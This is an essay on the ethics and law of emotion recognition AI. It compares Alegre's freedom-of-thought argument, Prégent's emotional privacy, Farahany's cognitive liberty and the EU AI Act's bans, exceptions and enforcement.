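Many systems are somewhat accurate but unreliable. Wang and Kosinski's model would expose some gay men who had kept their orientation private and wrongly label many straight men as gay. A ban on using it could be justified by privacy for the first group and by the rule against penalties for the second. Either rule is much harder to apply to a shop that measures its customers' moods badly and does nothing with the results.

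Alegre answers that the attempt is enough, because the threat of mind-reading makes people censor themselves. Privacy law offers a precedent in *Klass v. Germany* (1978), where the European Court held that a law permitting secret surveillance interferes with the privacy of everyone it might affect, because the threat alone restricts how freely they communicate. But the court then accepted the German law as necessary. An absolute right would not allow that justification, so under such a right fear alone could make a system unlawful.

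Prégent asks what would happen if emotion recognition systems worked. In one of her scenarios, described in Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?*, a system flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable when she arrives to operate. The surgeon is going through a divorce and is worried about one of her children. She has left those worries at home and insists that she can operate, but she has to explain her private life to her employer. The system may have detected her distress correctly, but she may still be fit to operate, so an accurate reading can lead to a bad decision.

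In another scenario, an official apologises in public for a fatal incident and the technology reports that the official feels no sorrow. The audience stops listening to the apology and discusses the mismatch. Prégent argues that people who deal with tragedy regularly cannot grieve each time, and that an apology also serves to accept responsibility and explain what will happen next.

Prégent calls what the surgeon and the official have lost "expressive discretion", the ability to manage how readable one's feelings are. This explains the harm of accurate systems better than Alegre's example of the witch trials, since the witchfinder was wrong. Better technology would therefore strengthen Prégent's objection, while it would remove an objection based on poor accuracy. But her account explains less about the harm of inaccurate systems. If the software classifies an employee's forced smile as real,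 she has kept her expressive discretion, even if she later loses her job because of it.

### A ban, exceptions or a different right

Some uses could help people. Prégent mentions medical diagnosis and tools for people who have difficulty recognising emotions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of data and AI, opposes bans on the technology. A law could instead ban only the harmful uses.

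If Alegre accepted consent as a justification, it would settle many medical cases. It would help less with accessibility, because someone who struggles to read faces would use the tool on other people, who may not have agreed to be analyzed. But the tool might only give its user an ability that most people already have, which makes it difficult to condemn without also condemning ordinary face-reading.

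Alegre is least willing to compromise when the objection is about safety. Fairbrother asked her about people who think about abusing children but have done nothing. She answered that the state must act as soon as someone's words or behaviour show a threat, but may not monitor what the population is thinking to find such people. An "aggression detector" at a station does something close to such monitoring, so her answer would count against it even if it prevented some attacks. A drowsiness detector in a car seems different, since tiredness is arguably a bodily condition rather than a thought or feeling.

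An absolute right can allow some medical treatment without consent. Ligthart and colleagues note that such treatment is in principle lawful under the absolute ban on inhuman treatment if it is medically necessary. Bublitz has proposed a similar exception to freedom of thought. It would apply only if, among other conditions, the patient cannot decide for herself, the treatment aims to restore her ability to think, and no less invasive method exists. In a lecture summarised in the Nathanson Centre's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*, he explains that this fits an absolute right because the drafters agreed that the right was absolute without settling every detail of its application. His exception would cover some psychiatric care but not police lie detection, which aims to solve crimes and not to help the suspect think.

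Prégent instead proposes a moral right to emotional privacy that other considerations can outweigh. A regulator would have to count the loss of expressive discretion as a serious harm, but could still approve a medical system whose benefits were greater. This right accommodates beneficial uses more easily than Alegre's ban does. But it gives up the main advantage of an absolute right, since a government or employer can always claim that its purpose is important enough to outweigh emotional privacy.

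Farahany proposes "cognitive liberty", which she defines in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) as a right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. It would protect a narrow category of thought absolutely and add a qualified right to mental privacy, which would cover much of what emotion recognition collects. She accepts, for instance, that an employer may have good reason to monitor whether a lorry driver is falling asleep, provided the device is used for nothing else.

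When Sutcliffe said in 2023 that existing human rights law made new rights unnecessary, Alegre agreed "completely", and she suspects that new ethical frameworks can be a way of ignoring the law. Her position is a fair reply to companies that prefer voluntary principles, but it is less effective against Farahany, who wants cognitive liberty to guide how courts interpret existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. The two lawyers disagree mainly about which right covers emotions. Farahany places them under privacy, which a court can balance against other interests, while Alegre places them under freedom of thought.

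## How the EU AI Act compares with her view

The EU banned some emotion recognition without deciding whether it violates freedom of thought. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans certain uses of AI, imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and leaves most of the rest unregulated. Alegre has commented on the Act only briefly, in her March 2024 remark to Park about the ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. Anything more about how she would judge the Act is an inference from her argument.

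### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The definition depends on the system's purpose, so a product sold to detect anger is covered even if it detects nothing. A company therefore cannot escape the rules by showing that its software does not work. Alegre reaches the same conclusion through her own argument.

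The Act's articles follow a series of numbered recitals, which explain them and guide courts in interpreting them. Recital 18, in the text published by the Council of the EU, counts anger, embarrassment, contempt and amusement as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the "mere detection" of a visible expression, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Software that detects a cashier's smile is therefore recognising emotion only if it also infers that she is happy.

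Alegre gives the example of a meeting room whose door opens only for smiling staff. Such a door can work without inferring happiness, so it may not count as emotion recognition under the Act, even though it makes employees act happy in the way she fears.

Other parts of the definition are unsettled. The law firm Bird & Bird argues in *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that regulators need to explain what "intention" means. One of its examples is a camera system that monitors railways and bridges for people who may be about to kill themselves, based on signs such as repeated stopping and starting. The firm also calls the biometric data requirement perhaps the most important part of the definition and the least clear.

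On the biometric data requirement, the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, distinguish between what people write and how they type. Software that infers an employee's unhappiness from her typing rhythm uses biometric data, but software that infers it from the words of her emails does not.

The Act's definition of emotion recognition also leaves out personality. It covers software that rates a job applicant as anxious from her voice, but may not cover software that rates her as conscientious, although Alegre objects to both.

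### What the Act bans

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans selling, supplying or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines interpret these exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use emotion recognition to prevent theft. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout.

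Under the guidelines, "workplace" includes recruitment, so an employer may not score applicants' anxiety in a video interview. But the ban protects only workers, students and applicants. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. A supermarket may also watch customers for signs that they intend to commit a robbery, if it excludes its staff from the analysis.

Point (f) does not mention biometric data or use the defined term "emotion recognition system". Taken literally, it would also ban software that infers employees' feelings from their emails. The Commission's guidelines nevertheless limit it to biometric data, in line with the definition, and Danish regulators do the same. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union will make the final decision on how to interpret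 the ban, and a literal interpretation would bring it closer to what Alegre wants.

It is similarly unclear whether the ban covers intentions, which appear in the definition but not in point (f). The American campaign group EPIC described the ban as covering both emotions and intentions in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on emotion recognition prohibition under EU AI Act*. If EPIC is wrong, an employer might lawfully use face analysis to work out which employees intend to resign.

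Point (f) contains no exception for consent, so an employee cannot make the system lawful by signing a form. This fits the stricter of Alegre's positions on consent. By contrast, since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people only where those people have not given explicit consent.

Two further bans concern beliefs and personality. Point (g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, race, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies everywhere. The scanner Alegre imagines at the door of a polling station would be illegal, as would a tool that labels a man gay from his photograph. The Act does allow some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including by police.

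Point (g) comes closer than any other provision of the Act to protecting the *forum internum* as the courts understand it, because it covers convictions and has no exception for medicine or safety. But it applies only to inferences from biometric data, so a company that infers political opinions from Facebook likes does not breach it.

Point (d) bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from an assessment of personality traits. Under Recital 42, people should be judged on what they have done, which is close to Alegre's rule against penalising people for their thoughts. But the word "solely" leaves a large gap, because police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts connected to a crime. Point (d) also concerns only crime, so it would not stop a car insurer from reviving Admiral's plan. The Act's high-risk list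 would not cover the plan either, since its insurance entry is limited to life and health policies.

Point (a) bans manipulation separately, which matters for Alegre's example of the gambling advertisement. The ban can apply to a practice that has either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, but the practice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Recital 29 adds that common and lawful advertising practices are not harmful manipulation in themselves. Alegre and Shull count unlawful manipulation as a harm in its own right, so they would object even if the user lost neither money nor health.

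### What the Act permits, and from when

Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban is high-risk under Annex III. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide for education technology companies, notes that people can also ask for an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk systems. That could help the rejected applicants Alegre describes.

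Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Even then, many systems will remain exempt from the high-risk duties. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before that date may keep selling the model without meeting those duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A shop could install a mood-reading camera in 2029 that has never gone through the Act's checks. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

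Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. The duty does not cover systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. For a shopper, notice is better than secrecy, but under Alegre's argument a sign at the entrance would not amount to consent, especially if every supermarket in town had one.

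Under Recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other rules, and the recital specifically mentions lie detectors and systems that detect emotional states. Nathalie Smuha, in her introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, likewise describes the duty to inform as applying only so far as the Act and data protection law allow such systems. A claimant could therefore still argue, as Alegre does, that a product that is lawful under the Act violates Article 9 of the European Convention. However, the EU is preparing to certify these products. The Omnibus gives emotion recognition its own code, AIB 0203, in the list that independent assessors use when they apply to check high-risk systems.

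The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24 justifies this partly by stating that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The Convention still binds those states, so Alegre's argument would apply to an intelligence service's emotion recognition even where the Act does not. Like her argument, Rinaldi's absolute prohibition would leave no room for a security exemption.

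The table sets out six uses. The right-hand column applies the premises of Alegre's argument and does not report verdicts she has given.

| Use | The EU AI Act | Alegre's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring pupils' emotions in class | Bans it, except for medical or safety reasons | Require a ban |
| Scoring a video job interview | Bans emotion scores drawn from face or voice, on the Commission's interpretation; treats other recruitment scoring as high-risk | Require a ban on inferring feelings or personality, whatever the data |
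| A shop camera that infers customers' moods | Permits it with notice; adds high-risk duties from December 2027 | Require a ban, even if the shop does nothing with the results |
| A police or border lie detector | Treats it as high-risk, with no duty to inform in some criminal investigations | Require a ban, since security cannot justify an interference |
| Inferring feelings from written text alone | Does not count it as emotion recognition; other rules may apply, for instance in recruitment | Require a ban unless the writer has really consented |
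| A driver-fatigue alarm | Does not count it as emotion recognition | Probably allow it, if tiredness is a bodily state and the alarm infers nothing else |

The Act and Alegre's argument agree fully only about emotion recognition in the classroom, apart from the Act's medical and safety exceptions, and probably about the fatigue alarm. If a private motorist's car also tried to detect anger, the Act would classify that system as high-risk rather than ban it, while Alegre's argument would rule it out unless consent could prevent the interference.

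### How the ban narrowed

According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace under the AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not ban emotion recognition. The proposal classed most uses as low-risk. Vidushi Marda and Ella Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and European Digital Rights (EDRi), called on the EU to ban the technology altogether. They criticised the science behind it, which they said even Ekman questions, and warned that the low-risk label might encourage companies to adopt it. Their ban would have been about as wide as Alegre's, but a large part of their case depended on the technology's failings.

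The EU's data protection authorities took a similar position. In a joint opinion in June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions for specific purposes such as some health uses.

Parliament's position partly matched Alegre's view. The version it adopted on 14 June 2023 would have banned emotion recognition in education, in workplaces, by police and at borders, EUbusiness reported. It would still have left the shop camera legal. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a compromise on 9 December 2023, and the final text dropped the bans on police and border use and added the exceptions for medicine and safety.

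### Enforcement so far

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About six months after enforcement became possible, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice.

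Part of the difficulty may be that so many authorities share enforcement. Ireland's draft law assigns the workplace ban to the Workplace Relations Commission and other bans to its central bank, media regulator and data protection authority. Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen enforces the ban on inferring emotions, while the data protection authority handles inferred beliefs and crime prediction, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. A Danish employer whose software inferred both emotions and political opinions would have to answer to two regulators.

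The Danish agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, in industries including telemarketing. No fine for inferring emotions has been reported yet, which is relevant to Alegre's wider complaint about enforcement.

### Different reasons for a ban

*Recital 44* explains why legislators banned emotion recognition at work and in education. It gives the scientific reasons first: people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the systems are unreliable and generalise poorly, which can lead to discrimination. It then adds that the systems are intrusive and that employers and schools have much more power than the people they assess. Denmark's information sheet *Forbudt brug af AI* puts unreliability first, stating that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from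 data.

Better technology would weaken the argument that these systems are unreliable, and perhaps the argument that they discriminate. The ban would still apply, because point (f) contains no test of accuracy. But the Act requires the Commission to keep the list of bans under review, and a vendor with convincing results could use them to argue for a wider exception. Greater accuracy would not weaken Alegre's argument or the recital's point about intrusion, because accurate inferences would reveal more of the inner life that she wants to protect. It might even strengthen the point about intrusion.

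The legislators did not base the ban on an absolute right. Recital 28 lists non-discrimination, data protection, privacy and the rights of the child among the rights that the prohibited practices violate. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits freedom of thought, which Article 10 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Privacy and data protection can be balanced against other interests, so legislators could ban software in offices while allowing it in shops, where customers can leave.

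However, unequal power does not fully explain which uses the Act bans. A traveller at a border or a suspect in a police station has less power than most job applicants and cannot walk out. Parliament's wider ban was more consistent with the reasoning of Recital 44. Alegre's premises avoid this inconsistency, but they also rule out uses that involve neither unequal power nor a decision about the person.
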